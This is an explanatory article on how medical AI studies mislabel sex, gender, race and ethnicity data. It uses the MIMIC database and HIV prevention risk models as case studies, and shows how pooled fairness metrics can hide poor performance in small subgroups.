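# How medical AI research confuses sex with gender and race with ethnicity, and what this does to fairness reporting

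## What the four variables mean and how fairness is measured across groups

Medical AI models estimate from a patient's data how likely it is that the patient has a disease, will stay long in hospital or will die there. Researchers who want to know whether such a model works equally well for different kinds of patients run a subgroup analysis: they measure its performance separately in each group and compare the results. Apart from age, the groups mostly come from two columns of the hospital's records, one for sex or gender and one for race or ethnicity. In a published paper those columns often shrink to something like this:

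| gender | race/ethnicity |
|---|---|
| M / F | White, Black, Hispanic, Asian |

A reader can't tell from this row where the M came from. A midwife may have recorded it at birth, a clerk may have copied it from a driving licence, or the patient may have ticked it on a form last week. The row also doesn't show whether a Black patient from the Dominican Republic counts as Black or as Hispanic, who decided, or what happened to people who fitted none of the categories. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) notes that "Asian" in US health data typically covers both Indian and Chinese patients. Readers need to know how patients were assigned to "Hispanic" or "F" to interpret an error rate for that group.

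### Sex and gender

Sex is a classification by bodily traits. *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report from the US National Academies, lists five kinds: external genitalia, secondary sex characteristics, gonads, chromosomes and hormones. Someone looks at a newborn's genitals and records male or female, and hospital forms use that entry, called sex assigned at birth, instead of a check of all five.

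Recording sex as M or F works for most people because their sex traits usually go together. People with intersex traits are the exception, and estimates of their number depend on which variations are counted. *Developing Measures of Intersex Status/Differences in Sex Development at the Population Level* (Dalke and Becker, 2022) gives 1.7% of people as the highest estimate for any variation, but only 0.02 to 0.05% for visible genital difference. *Sex Trouble* (Albert and Delano, 2022), a critique of how medical machine learning handles these variables, cites 1.7 to 4%. Whichever figure is right, most people in the broader count probably have an ordinary M or F in their records, because nothing at birth raised doubt about their sex.

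The traits also change over a lifetime. Albert and Delano give the example of women after the menopause, who have less oestrogen than younger women but are still recorded as F. A model that uses F as a stand-in for hormone levels will be inaccurate for many patients who are neither intersex nor transgender.

Gender is the social side of being a man, a woman or another gender. It includes gender identity (a person's own sense of their gender), how they signal it through dress and behaviour, and how others treat them and expect them to act. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex they were assigned at birth, while a cisgender person's matches it. Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools* that many people treat "sex" and "gender" as interchangeable because most people are cisgender, which seems right. This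 also explains why the habit rarely has a visible effect on overall results, since nearly everyone recorded as M would be recorded as M under any definition.

Hospitals also record administrative gender, the male or female entry used for billing and identification, which may reflect sex, legal status or identity. Legal sex can also be inconsistent, because a transgender person's passport and birth certificate may list different sexes. The National Academies panel on sex and gender favoured asking two questions, one about sex assigned at birth and one about current gender identity. Researchers can then identify transgender patients by comparing the answers, which they can't do with a single M/F item.

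Even good separate questions about sex and gender would not separate their effects. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, point out that a sex variable often reflects the influence of gender, and vice versa. For example, if doctors take women's chest pain less seriously, the data will show a difference between patients recorded as F and M. Albert and Delano often write "sex/gender" to show how closely the two are linked.

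### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

Race is a social classification of people, often tied to appearance and descent. *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (National Academies, 2025) adds that people devised this classification to rank one another, and it rejects race as a biological concept. The categories change with time and place. In the early twentieth century, Americans commonly regarded Italian, Jewish and Irish people as races, and the US census has changed its list of races nearly every decade since 1790.

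Ethnicity is membership in a group with shared culture, language or origin. African Americans, Haitian Americans and Nigerian Americans would tick the same race box on a US form, but they differ in migration history and often in language.

Genetic ancestry is descent estimated from DNA. Each parent passes on a reshuffled half of their DNA, so a person's genome combines segments of DNA from a small subset of their ancestors. Geneticists usually group similar genomes into clusters, then name each cluster after a place or a people. The National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023) traces much of the trouble with these labels to the naming step, where the names come from outside genetics. Ancestry labels also depend on how far back one looks. People "of European ancestry", for example, owe much of their DNA to populations that lived in central Asia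 and the Middle East 8,000 years ago.

Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry overlap because all three concern common descent. Families who lived near each other for generations tend to share DNA, a language, and the features that other people read as race. But the three match only loosely. For example, Hispanic or Latino people have African, European and Indigenous American ancestry in widely varying proportions, so the label is a poor predictor of any one person's genome. Sometimes a researcher needs none of the three. An optical sensor that reads light through the skin, for instance, depends on pigment, which correlates only roughly with recorded race.

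### The American and British questions

Under the 1997 version of the US federal standard, Directive 15 of the Office of Management and Budget, forms asked about race and ethnicity separately. People could choose more than one of at least five race categories, but the only ethnicity categories were "Hispanic or Latino" and "not Hispanic or Latino". The government replaced the two questions with a single combined question in 2024, but older data still record race and ethnicity separately. Many people with roots in Latin America regard Hispanic as their race, and the National Academies committee on biomedical research notes that they find a separate race question hard to answer.

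The census for England and Wales has one ethnicity question, "What is your ethnic group?" The answers are grouped under broad headings such as White, Asian and Black, with narrower boxes such as Irish, Indian and Caribbean. The census has no separate race question and no Hispanic box. British health records use similar lists. The table shows how differently the systems classify three imaginary patients. Its third column is the merged version that many American researchers build from the two older questions.

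| Patient | US, two questions | US, merged column | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, born in Cuba | Race: Black. Ethnicity: Hispanic | Hispanic | A box under "Black" |
| Parents from India | Race: Asian. Ethnicity: not Hispanic | Asian | Indian |
| Parents from Mexico, sees Hispanic as a race | Race: other or blank. Ethnicity: Hispanic | Hispanic | No box of its own, so probably a write-in |

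"Ethnicity" may be a yes-or-no variable in an American paper, while in a British one it is a long list of categories that mixes colour and nationality. Anyone who combines results from both countries under that heading is combining different variables.

### Three faults

The first fault is labelling a variable as something other than what the data record. Albert and Delano call this "sex/gender slippage" when it involves sex and gender. They cite a 2017 study by Walsh and colleagues, which predicted suicide attempts from hospital records and reported "gender" as a significant predictor. The medical centre that supplied the records only began collecting gender identity that year, so the column almost certainly held something else. The error matters here because transgender people have a much higher suicide risk. Deb and colleagues use a narrower test, which checks whether the label matches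 the answer options. A question headed "gender" that offers male and female fails. A reviewer can apply this test from the wording alone, but it cannot show what the patient or the clerk meant.

Merging race and ethnicity into one variable is a different problem, because it loses information even when a paper discloses the merge. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019) studied 129,633 hospital patients at Stanford. They recorded patients as Hispanic if the ethnicity field said so, and otherwise used the race field. This put 21,978 people in the "Hispanic" group. The published table doesn't show how many of them were also Black, and the 5,202 patients in the "Black" row include none of them. Pfohl and colleagues state their rule openly, so this is not conflation in the strict sense, which requires merging without saying so.

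The two treatments of Hispanic origin can occur in one paper. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared groups in several public image collections. In their retinal images, the White, Black and Asian groups add up to all 3,000 test patients, and so do the Hispanic and non-Hispanic groups, so each of the 104 Hispanic patients is also counted under a race. In their chest radiographs, 552 "Hispanic or Latino" patients form a separate race group alongside White, Black and Asian. They followed the columns that came with each dataset, but a reader who compares the race results across the two kinds of image is comparing groups that are defined differently. The paper also uses "gender" in its title and "sex" in its text.

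The last fault is the undefined variable, a field headed "sex" or "race" with no account of who filled it in or what it was meant to record. Albert and Delano call this "sex confusion" where it concerns sex. None of the machine learning papers they found on electronic health records discussed how the sex data had been gathered or what the data meant. An undefined variable is the hardest of the three faults to repair. An author can correct a wrong label by changing a word, the kind of change that journ​al naming guidelines call for. Separating merged variables requires the original columns. Defining an undefined field requires the hospital's old forms and possibly the recollections of front-desk staff.

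### Measures of performance

Most of these models give each patient a score, and the hospital acts when the score reaches a threshold. Each patient then falls into one of four categories: caught (has the condition and the model flags it), missed, false alarm, or correctly cleared. The usual measures are calculated from the number of patients in each category or from the scores.

| Measure | Definition |
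|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Caught ÷ all patients with the condition |
| False negative rate | Missed ÷ all patients with the condition, or 1 − sensitivity |
| False positive rate | False alarms ÷ all patients without the condition |
| AUC (area under the ROC curve) | The chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, counting ties as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect |
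| Calibration | The match between predicted and actual risk: of patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the condition |

To compare sensitivity, false negative rates or false positive rates, researchers apply one threshold to everyone, work out the rate in each group, and take the difference. With more than two groups they often report the highest minus the lowest. If the false negative rate and the false positive rate are both equal across groups, the model satisfies a criterion called equalized odds. In symbols, for any two groups *a* and *b*,

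P(flag | group *a*, outcome *y*) = P(flag | group *b*, outcome *y*),

both for patients with the condition (*y* = 1) and for patients without it (*y* = 0).

A group's AUC, by contrast, compares its members' scores only with one another and doesn't depend on a particular threshold. If a model adds ten points to every score in one group, the order within that group stays the same, and so does its AUC. But more of its members cross the threshold, so its sensitivity and false positive rate both rise. Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest radiograph models and, within one hospital, found no statistically significant race gap in AUC in any of them. The gap in false positive rates, which AUC alone would have missed, was significant in 107 models, with a median difference between the highest and lowest groups of 12 false alarms per 100 radiographs without the finding.

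Chance alone can produce a gap between groups. The gap is the highest group's value minus the lowest, so it cannot be negative, and because each group has a limited number of patients, it comes out above zero even when the model performs equally well for all groups. In that same hospital, the median race gap in AUC was 0.060, and Lotfinia and colleagues calculated that chance would produce a gap of about 0.046. They also warn that a statistically non-significant gap is not evidence of equal performance, because for the median model their test could detect only gaps of roughly 0.08 or more.

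Researchers compare calibration across groups by checking predicted risk against observed risk in each one. If a model overstates one group's risk, clinicians who use the same treatment threshold for everyone will treat that group at a lower true risk than other patients.

Which measure should be equal across groups depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. Pfohl and colleagues argue for equal error rates when missed cases and false alarms both harm the patient. When staff can follow up only a few patients, or have begun to ignore alerts, they think equal calibration or equal predictive values may suit better. Predictive values are the share of flagged patients who have the condition and the share of cleared patients who do not.

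### What a pooled rate conceals

Every faulty column affects these measures through the same piece of arithmetic. The number of patients that a model catches overall is the sum of those it catches in each group. Dividing by the number of patients with the condition gives

overall sensitivity = *w*₁ × sensitivity₁ + *w*₂ × sensitivity₂ + …,

where each weight *w* is that group's share of all patients *with the condition*. The false negative rate follows the same rule with the same weights. For the false positive rate, the weights are shares of the patients without the condition. A pooled rate is therefore a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, and a small subgroup has little pull on it.

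Take some invented numbers. Among White patients, 200 have a disease and the model misses 40, a false negative rate of 20%. Among Asian patients, 100 have it and the model misses 20, which is also 20%. The published table shows no gap at all. Now split the Asian patients into two detailed groups:

| Group | Patients with the disease | Missed | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed group A | 75 | 9 | 12% |
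| Detailed group B | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| Both, as "Asian" | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The average across groups A and B is 0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 44% = 20%. This average hides the 32-point gap between A and B and looks fair, even though patients in group B go undiagnosed more than twice as often as White patients.

The same happens in an M/F column. If 1 in 100 patients with a disease is transgender, and the model misses the disease in all of them and in 20% of the other patients, the overall false negative rate is 20.8%, which is too close to 20% for anyone to notice the failure.

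Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, turned the identity round to ask how badly a group could be doing, given only the overall figure. The worst case arises when the model catches every patient outside the group, so that all the misses fall within it. If the group's share is *x*, then overall sensitivity = *x* × (group sensitivity) + (1 − *x*) × 1, which rearranges to

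lowest possible group sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ *x*.

For one commercial chest X-ray product, published studies gave an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. Sensitivity for women could be as low as 66% if it were 100% for men. For a group with a 14% share, which was typical for Asian patients in the studies that reported race, the minimum is zero. These minimums are the lowest values consistent with the published figures, not evidence that the product performs that badly. Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients, but the calculation strictly requires its share of patients with the disease. If women were 40% of the patients with the disease, the minimum for women would be 60%.

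Calibration errors can cancel out in a similar way. A model that gives everyone a 10% risk looks perfectly calibrated overall if half the patients have a true risk of 5% and the other half 15%. The pooled AUC depends partly on how patients in one group score relative to patients in another, so it is not a weighted average of the groups' own AUCs.

Splitting the groups is the obvious solution, but it requires more patients. For a tuberculosis detector with a sensitivity near 90%, in a population where one person in ten has the disease, Walston and colleagues estimate that a usable comparison needs about 139 tuberculosis cases of each sex, or roughly 1,400 patients of each sex in total. Every further division raises the number of patients needed, which is the main practical argument for keeping the groups broad.

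## The MIMIC hospital database and its gender and race columns

Many researchers who build medical prediction models download their records, including the demographic columns, from a database that someone else assembled, and never see a patient or an intake form. One of the most popular is MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which a team based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology builds from the files of a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (2024), by Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, describes the current generation, which covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022. Version 3.0, from July 2024, has records on 364,627 people, of whom 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department. The team replaced patients' identifiers with random numbers and shifted all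 the dates, but did not clean the data, so that the records would resemble a real hospital's.

Anyone who passes an identity check, takes a course on research with human subjects and signs a data use agreement can work with MIMIC. PhysioNet, the website that hosts it, lists 5,673 publications that cite MIMIC-IV. This figure only roughly indicates how widely AI researchers use the database, because it includes clinical studies without AI and may include papers that cite MIMIC-IV without using it. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, mentions a ready-made software pipeline that prepares the records for predicting deaths, readmissions and length of stay. Barlas argues that the data suit only a narrow set of purposes, and that researchers may use them for others because so few alternatives of this size exist.

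### The gender column

MIMIC-IV has a table with one row per patient and a "gender" column that holds an F or an M. The official page on the table, MIMIC's *patients table*, defines the column this way: "gender is the genotypical sex of the patient." Genotypical sex would be sex as determined from a person's chromosomes.

This can hardly be literally true. Johnson and colleagues drew the data from the hospital-wide record system and the intensive care unit's bedside software, and hospitals do not test every patient's chromosomes. Testing 364,627 people would also have found some with XXY chromosomes or a single X. But Brown University's *Dataset Demographics*, a summary of the database, lists 191,984 patients as female and 172,643 as male, which accounts for all of them. With only two values and no gaps, the column looks much more like a required field on a registration screen than a set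 of test results.

MIMIC-IV's definition was probably copied from MIMIC's *The patients table*, the equivalent page for the earlier MIMIC-III, which contains the same sentence.

Emergency visits have a separate table, to which the team added a gender column in May 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV-ED*, 2023). MIMIC's page for this table, *edstays table*, describes the column as "the patient's administrative gender as documented in the hospital system". The two tables share patient numbers, so the same person's value can be labelled genotypical sex in one and administrative gender in the other. Both values most likely come from the same entry at the registration desk.

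A user trying to follow the American Medical Association's guidance on reporting sex and gender raised the mismatch on MIMIC's GitHub repository and asked whether the hospital had genotyped its patients. If it had, the user wrote, the column should be called sex. If patients or staff had supplied the answer, the user wanted to know what question was on the form. No reply from the maintainers appears with the question, and the documentation still has the old sentence.

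Another user, Incantatoric, asked in *Replicating the Demographics Table in the MIMIC-IV Paper* what "Female Administrative Gender" meant in a table of the 2023 article that introduced the database. Nobody answered that either. The row label shows that MIMIC's makers have also used "administrative gender" for the main database. It is the more believable of the two descriptions, but it is still ambiguous.

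MIMIC's patients table is meant for facts that stay constant through a person's life, so it stores gender as a single letter per patient. If a patient's recorded gender changed between a visit in 2010 and another in 2020, the table would contain only one of the two values and no sign of the change. The emergency table, which has an entry for every visit, might show it.

### The race column

The values in MIMIC-III's ETHNICITY column mixed race with region of origin. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), a study of how clinicians write about patients, gives the example "Asian – Vietnamese". In *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026), a sample of about 3,350 MIMIC-III patients had 36 values in this column. The most common were White, at 71%, and Black/African American, at 9%. The column's heading was wrong by the federal standard of the time, which classified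 White and Black as races.

In MIMIC-IV, the column is called "race". The name probably changed from "ethnicity" in version 2.0, which MIMIC's change log dates to 12 June 2022. The log entries for that release include one for the admissions table, which contains the column. The emergency table had gained its own "race" column a month earlier. MIMIC's page for the admissions table lists a "race" column but still describes it as "ethnicity" further down.

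The new heading fits the contents no better, because Hispanic is one of the values. *Evaluating the Fairness of the MIMIC-IV Dataset and a Baseline Algorithm* (2024), an audit of models that predict length of stay, lists Hispanic among the "racial categories", next to Black and Asian. The documentation does not make clear whether the hospital asked one question or someone later combined the answers to two. Either way, each admission has only one value, so the column cannot show which patients are both Black and Hispanic. A combined question avoids this problem if patients can tick several boxes and the database keeps every answer.

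*Pain Reassessment* also used MC-MED, a database of emergency visits that keeps race and ethnicity in separate fields. In MC-MED, 28% of patients are recorded as Hispanic under ethnicity and 34% as "Other" under race. Many patients are probably in both groups, since Hispanic patients often find no race option that fits them. In MIMIC's combined column, these patients could appear as Hispanic instead. "Other" therefore covers different kinds of people in the two databases, and a model's error rate for that group in one database is weak evidence of its error rate in the second.

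Even within MIMIC, the "Other" group is hard to interpret. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested whether adding data from other hospital departments makes a model fairer, and sorted MIMIC-IV admissions into Asian, Black, Hispanic, Other and White. Across its three admission types, "Other" has 3,761 admissions, slightly more than the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups combined (3,742), and it makes up 43% of urgent admissions. If a model's accuracy changes for "Other", nobody can tell which racial or ethnic groups the change affects.

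The entries can also vary for a single patient. On the project's GitHub forum, a user who wanted to check a model for bias listed ten admissions of one person. Staff had recorded this patient as Asian three times, "Other" three times, White twice and "multiple race/ethnicity" twice. MIMIC's page for the admissions table warns that these details may change between stays because the hospital records them again at each admission.

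Researchers then need a rule for choosing one value. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) uses each patient's most frequent value. For the ten admissions above, this gives a tie between Asian and "Other". *Pain Reassessment* takes each patient's characteristics from their earliest admission in its sample. *See Me, Believe Me* removes "other", "multi-race" and "unable to obtain" entries, on the grounds that they do not point clearly to any race. All three rules are defensible, but they can put the same person in different groups, or in none.

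Such changes are uncommon overall but very common in some groups. Salhi, Macy and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency of Discordant Documentation of Patient Race and Ethnicity*, studied people who visited Michigan emergency departments at least twice within the same hospital or health system. The recorded race or ethnicity differed between visits for 1.7% of 403,587 adults and 7.0% of 121,839 children. Their counts imply a rate below 1% for adults first recorded as White and about 38% for those first recorded as multiracial. An analyst who sees only the 1.7% could easily dismiss the problem as too small to matter.

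### How the fields get filled in

The entries in these columns depend first on the options on the registration screen. US record systems start from the categories of HL7, a standards body for health data, and each health system adapts them to its own purposes, according to *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025). That paper cites an attempt to combine records from 56 institutions, which required reconciling ten schemes. In *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, one health system's form had 6 options for race, another's had 17 and a third's had 49.

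The patient isn't always the one who then chooses an option. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, describe clerks who judged race by a patient's surname or appearance. Staff often feel awkward about asking, and in one survey 28% of respondents were uncomfortable giving this information to a clerk. At the children's emergency department in *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, registration staff routinely either ask the family or record what they observe.

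MIMIC's page on emergency visits describes the race column there as "self-reported". That may be true of most entries, but Barlas points out that intensive care and emergency patients are sometimes unconscious or otherwise unable to communicate. In MIMIC-III, the values "unable to obtain" and "patient declined to answer" suggest that the hospital's staff did not always guess when they had no answer, but it is unknown how often they did.

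Error rates in hospital race and ethnicity records vary widely when the records are compared with patients' own answers. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which hospital records correctly identified 71% of the patients who called themselves Black and 84% of those who called themselves Hispanic, and rarely put anyone in either group by mistake. Tsalidis and colleagues report a much worse result from a New York City health system, where two thirds of the patients who entered their own race and ethnicity chose something different from their record.

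The largest comparison shows how much the form itself contributes. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their answers in the census and other Census Bureau surveys. Of these patients, 19.3% had no race or ethnicity in their medical record. Among those with an entry in both sources, 8.0% had entries that disagreed. Two patterns point to missing options on the form:

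- About 136,000 patients were Hispanic in the census data but not in their medical record, and 28% of them came from just ten of the 1,290 practices.
- About 125,000 patients had several races in the census data and one in their medical record. Of these, 86% came from large practices that had not recorded a single multiracial patient.

Better forms would not remove all the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues found that 5.1% of people gave non-matching answers even in two similar Census Bureau surveys taken at most a few years apart. Some people see themselves differently over time, and one member of a household often answers for everyone, so the researchers do not treat the census answer as the correct one. The choice of source still changes medical findings. Type 2 diabetes was 1.4 percentage points more common among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients than among White patients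 when race was taken from medical records, and 5.5 points more common when it was taken from census answers.

A 2024 study by Foer and colleagues, summarised in CRICO's *Utilization of electronic health record sex and gender demographic fields*, found that administrators use these fields more than clinicians do, and raised doubts about their accuracy. *Birth sex (biologic phenotypic sex) vs Administrative sex*, guidance on care quality measures from ONC, the US government's health technology office, allows hospitals to use administrative sex when a record lacks the patient's sex at birth. This is a sensible way to avoid gaps in a quality report, but anyone who reuses the resulting data will not know which patients had the substitute.

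### Other hospitals' definitions

Data dictionaries, in which a database's owners define its columns, differ a good deal on this point. The table compares MIMIC's two definitions with those in *Gender*, from the University of North Carolina's research institute, NC TraCS, and *Demographics*, from UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Texas.

| Dictionary | Heading | Values | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|---|
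| MIMIC, patients table | Gender | F, M | The patient's genotype |
| MIMIC, emergency visits | Gender | One letter | The hospital's administrative entry |
| NC TraCS | Gender | Female, Male, or unknown | The patient's own answer |
| UT Southwestern | Sex | Male, Female, Other, Unknown | None |

A researcher who pooled these databases would probably merge all four columns into one M/F variable. Only the North Carolina dictionary lists the patient as the source, yet its column would fail Deb and colleagues' test of whether headings match their answer options. UT Southwestern's heading fits its options better, but its dictionary has no information on who chose the answer.

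UT Southwestern also keeps race and ethnicity, which MIMIC merges, in separate fields, and lists Hispanic only under ethnicity. A researcher could therefore count the patients who are both Black and Hispanic. The separate fields still don't show who filled in the form.

### From the database to the published paper

Researchers who download MIMIC can't correct its gender and race columns. They can't ask the patients, because the MIMIC team removed all names and the data use agreement forbids trying to identify them. They also can't see who typed an entry or when it changed, because the team removed the audit trails, which log what staff did to each record. The download doesn't include the original intake form either. Barlas regards the removal of the audit trails as a loss of useful information about how people worked with the system.

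What authors can do is choose their words, and they choose differently.

| Paper | Heading in MIMIC | Wording in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice in Medical Records* (2023) | Ethnicity | Race |
| *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* | Gender, race | Sex, race and ethnicity |
| *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) | Gender, race | Gender, race (combined with ethnicity) |
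| *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* | Gender, ethnicity | "The release recorded gender as F"; a combined race and ethnicity field |

Some of these changes add information that the database does not contain. *Intersectionality and Testimonial Injustice* converted each ethnicity into the race "often associated" with it, and the researchers looked up an association when they didn't know of one. Its race column is therefore partly the researchers' guess about the patients. The echocardiogram study's "sex" label may well be right for nearly every patient, but the researchers had no more evidence for "sex" than for "gender".

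*Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025) is probably another example. It uses public records of emergency visits to one US medical centre from 2011 to 2019, which matches MIMIC's emergency data, and it lists "self-reported gender" among its variables. If the data are MIMIC's, that column is officially defined as administrative gender, and "self-reported" describes the race column next to it. A reader would reasonably believe that patients had stated their own gender.

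Repeating the database's heading "gender" is the easiest choice, and it can be a reasonable one because it helps readers compare a study with earlier studies on the same data. Shared code also carries the column names from one project to the next. But a wrong heading spreads in the same way. The wording in *Pain Reassessment* avoids this with little extra effort, since "the release recorded gender as F" is true whatever the F means.

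Tsalidis and colleagues want developers to attach a statement about race and ethnicity data to every medical AI model. Developers would describe how the hospital collected the data or, if they don't know, say so and add that they cannot vouch for its quality. Tsalidis and colleagues expect many developers to need this disclaimer at first, but hope that buyers and regulators will come to prefer models with a description of the method. Most authors using MIMIC would need something close to the disclaimer, because the documentation contains little about the method beyond "self-reported". The proposal covers only race and ethnicity, though the same statement would work for sex and gender. Its weakness is that readers can easily skip a stock sentence that appears in thousands of papers, and adding one doesn't correct any entries in the data.

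MIMIC's maintainers are better placed to help, because every author starts from their documentation. They could replace "genotypical sex" with "administrative gender", publish the wording of the hospital's registration questions, and explain how Hispanic came to be a value in the race column. Barlas also concludes that the database needs fuller descriptions of whom and what its data represent. These changes would not fix past entries, but they would give authors accurate descriptions to copy.

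## HIV risk prediction and the meaning of the sex field

A vague sex column does limited harm in a table of patient characteristics, but it can do more when a model uses it to choose which patients should hear about pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP). People without HIV take this medicine to avoid catching the virus. Greene reports in *Analytical tool could identify more patients at risk of contracting HIV*, an article from the health system Kaiser Permanente, that the daily pill is more than 99% effective.

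Most people who could benefit from PrEP don't take it. *Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm to identify candidates* (Krakower, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 1.1 million Americans had a medical reason to use PrEP but only 100,000 got a prescription in 2017. Appointments are short, and many primary care doctors know little about PrEP or aren't sure prescribing it is their job.

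Researchers have tried to help by training models to turn the diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and demographic entries in a patient's health record into a risk score. A high score prompts the doctor to bring up PrEP. The doctor and patient still decide whether to use it, but if the model misses a patient, the doctor may never bring it up.

### The Kaiser Permanente model

Julia Marcus and colleagues published one of the best-known of these models in *The Lancet HIV* in July 2019. According to the medical news site MDedge, they developed it on the records of 3,143,963 Kaiser members from 2007 to 2014, of whom 701 caught HIV, and tested it on 606,701 members from 2015 to 2017. They considered 81 variables and kept 44. In the test data the model flagged 13,463 people, or 2.2%, as being at high or very high risk. Greene gives the results for men and women:

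| Recorded sex | New infections | Flagged beforehand | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 69 | 32 | 46.4% |
| Female | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 83 | 32 | 38.6% |

The model's AUC was 0.86 in the development data, compared with roughly 0.6 for earlier HIV tools. The model missed every woman who caught HIV, which a reader could not tell from the AUC or the overall sensitivity.

Fourteen women is a small sample, but the gap in the model's sensitivity between women and men is almost certainly real. If the model were as sensitive for women as for men, the chance of missing all 14 would be about 1 in 6,000. The sample is too small to measure its sensitivity for women precisely, since a model that caught one woman in five would still miss all 14 about 4% of the time. Jonathan Volk, the study's senior author, suggested that a woman's risk may depend on her partner's risk factors, which her own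 record doesn't contain. If this plausible explanation is right, a better definition of F would not have helped the model find these women.

The definition matters more for the patients recorded as M. Albert and Delano point out that male sex was one of the six most predictive features. Most new infections in the US are among men who have sex with men, so an M probably raised the score because it was a weak sign that the patient might belong to that group. If the hospital records a transgender woman whose partners are men as M, the entry raises her score. If she has it changed to F, her score probably falls even though her risk of catching HIV is the same, and she could miss out on being offered PrEP.

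Marcus and colleagues suggested that a prediction model for females might suit transgender women best. That wouldn't settle which model to use for a transgender woman whose record still has an M. They also reported that they couldn't assess sensitivity by gender identity, because too few transgender patients had caught HIV. Albert and Delano complain that this wording seems to imply that cisgender people have no gender identity. The complaint is a little harsh, since with 83 infections in the test data there may have been one transgender case or none. Still, even with no infections among transgender patients, a team can publish how many of these patients its model flagged, and how many of those flagged had an M or an F in their records.

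### Confusion, slippage and obsession

Albert and Delano use HIV models as their main case study of sex confusion, sex/gender slippage and a third error, sex obsession. Sex confusion is especially common. Before hospitals had a field for gender identity, many transgender patients may have changed their sex entry so that staff would treat them with respect. Local rules on name changes could affect whether they were able to do so. Two hospitals may therefore record similar patients differently, and one hospital's entries may shift in meaning when the rules change.

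Krakower and colleagues built their model on data from Atrius Health, a group of clinics in Massachusetts, which had no data on gender identity. *Appendix material for "Development and validation of an automated HIV prediction algorithm"* lists "Sex or gender" as a predictor. The main paper describes matching patients by sex, then refers to gender at Atrius as a binary entry. All three phrases probably refer to the same column in the data.

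Sex/gender slippage is easy to find in this literature too. Albert and Delano note that the abstract of Ridgway and colleagues (2018) lists gamong the model's inputs "gender", though the data were for "sex". A table of the patients who triggered an alert lists males, females and one "transgender female", so at least one record held more than an M or an F. In Walsh and colleagues' suicide-risk model, the same slippage could spread transgender patients' higher risk across the M and F groups.

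A Spanish study of COVID-19 explained differences between male and female patients partly by women's childcare duties. Albert and Delano object that the researchers apparently took M and F from a sex field, which may not match how each patient lives. They don't object to social explanations of medical results, and this one may well be right.

The third error, sex obsession, is the belief that sex, usually sex assigned at birth, is the most important variable. Even if every M and F in the Kaiser data correctly recorded sex assigned at birth, the model would group transgender women with cisgender men, and transgender men with cisgender women, although their bodies and partners may be quite different. Albert and Delano cite an Australian discussion paper on how these differences could affect HIV risk. For example, a surgically constructed vagina may have different properties from other vaginas,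 and testosterone may reduce lubrication in transgender men. Sexual practices also vary with gender.

Their evidence for all three errors comes from how researchers describe their data. They don't show that any HIV model performed worse for transgender patients, and they consider the available data too poor to draw conclusions about bias, which may be too pessimistic. Krakower and colleagues also tested their model at Fenway Health, a Boston health centre that specialises in care for sexual and gender minorities. Of its 33,404 patients, 6.5% were transgender or gender non-conforming, and 423 patients caught HIV. If the 6.5% had only a proportional share of the infections, there would be about 27 cases among them, enough to estimate the model's sensitivity for this group to within about 19 percentage points. The published sensitivity, 46.3%, is for the whole clinic, and the appendix's table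 of infected patients has a row for males but none for transgender patients.

The Atrius model avoids one problem with the Kaiser model, perhaps by accident. Changing a patient's sex entry from M to F would not change the score. For each infected patient, the researchers selected up to 50 uninfected patients of the same recorded sex. The two groups then had similar proportions of men, so the sex entry could do little to tell them apart, and it was not among the final 23 predictors. Those predictors still came mostly from men's records, since 120 of the 150 infected patients in the development data were male.

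### Measures that fit the question

Albert and Delano's main advice is to stop treating sex/gender as one stable category and to record more specific information. They suggest recording sex assigned at birth separately from current sex, and adding gender identity and hormone status. They also recommend an organ inventory, a list of the organs a patient has. This helps cisgender patients too, since it would show that a woman who has had a hysterectomy has no uterus.

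They also want researchers to say where their sex data came from, much as Tsalidis and colleagues propose for race and ethnicity, and when the field's options changed. They advise testing directly whether an effect differs between the sexes. A statistically significant treatment effect in women but not in men doesn't by itself show a sex difference, because the two effects may be nearly the same size.

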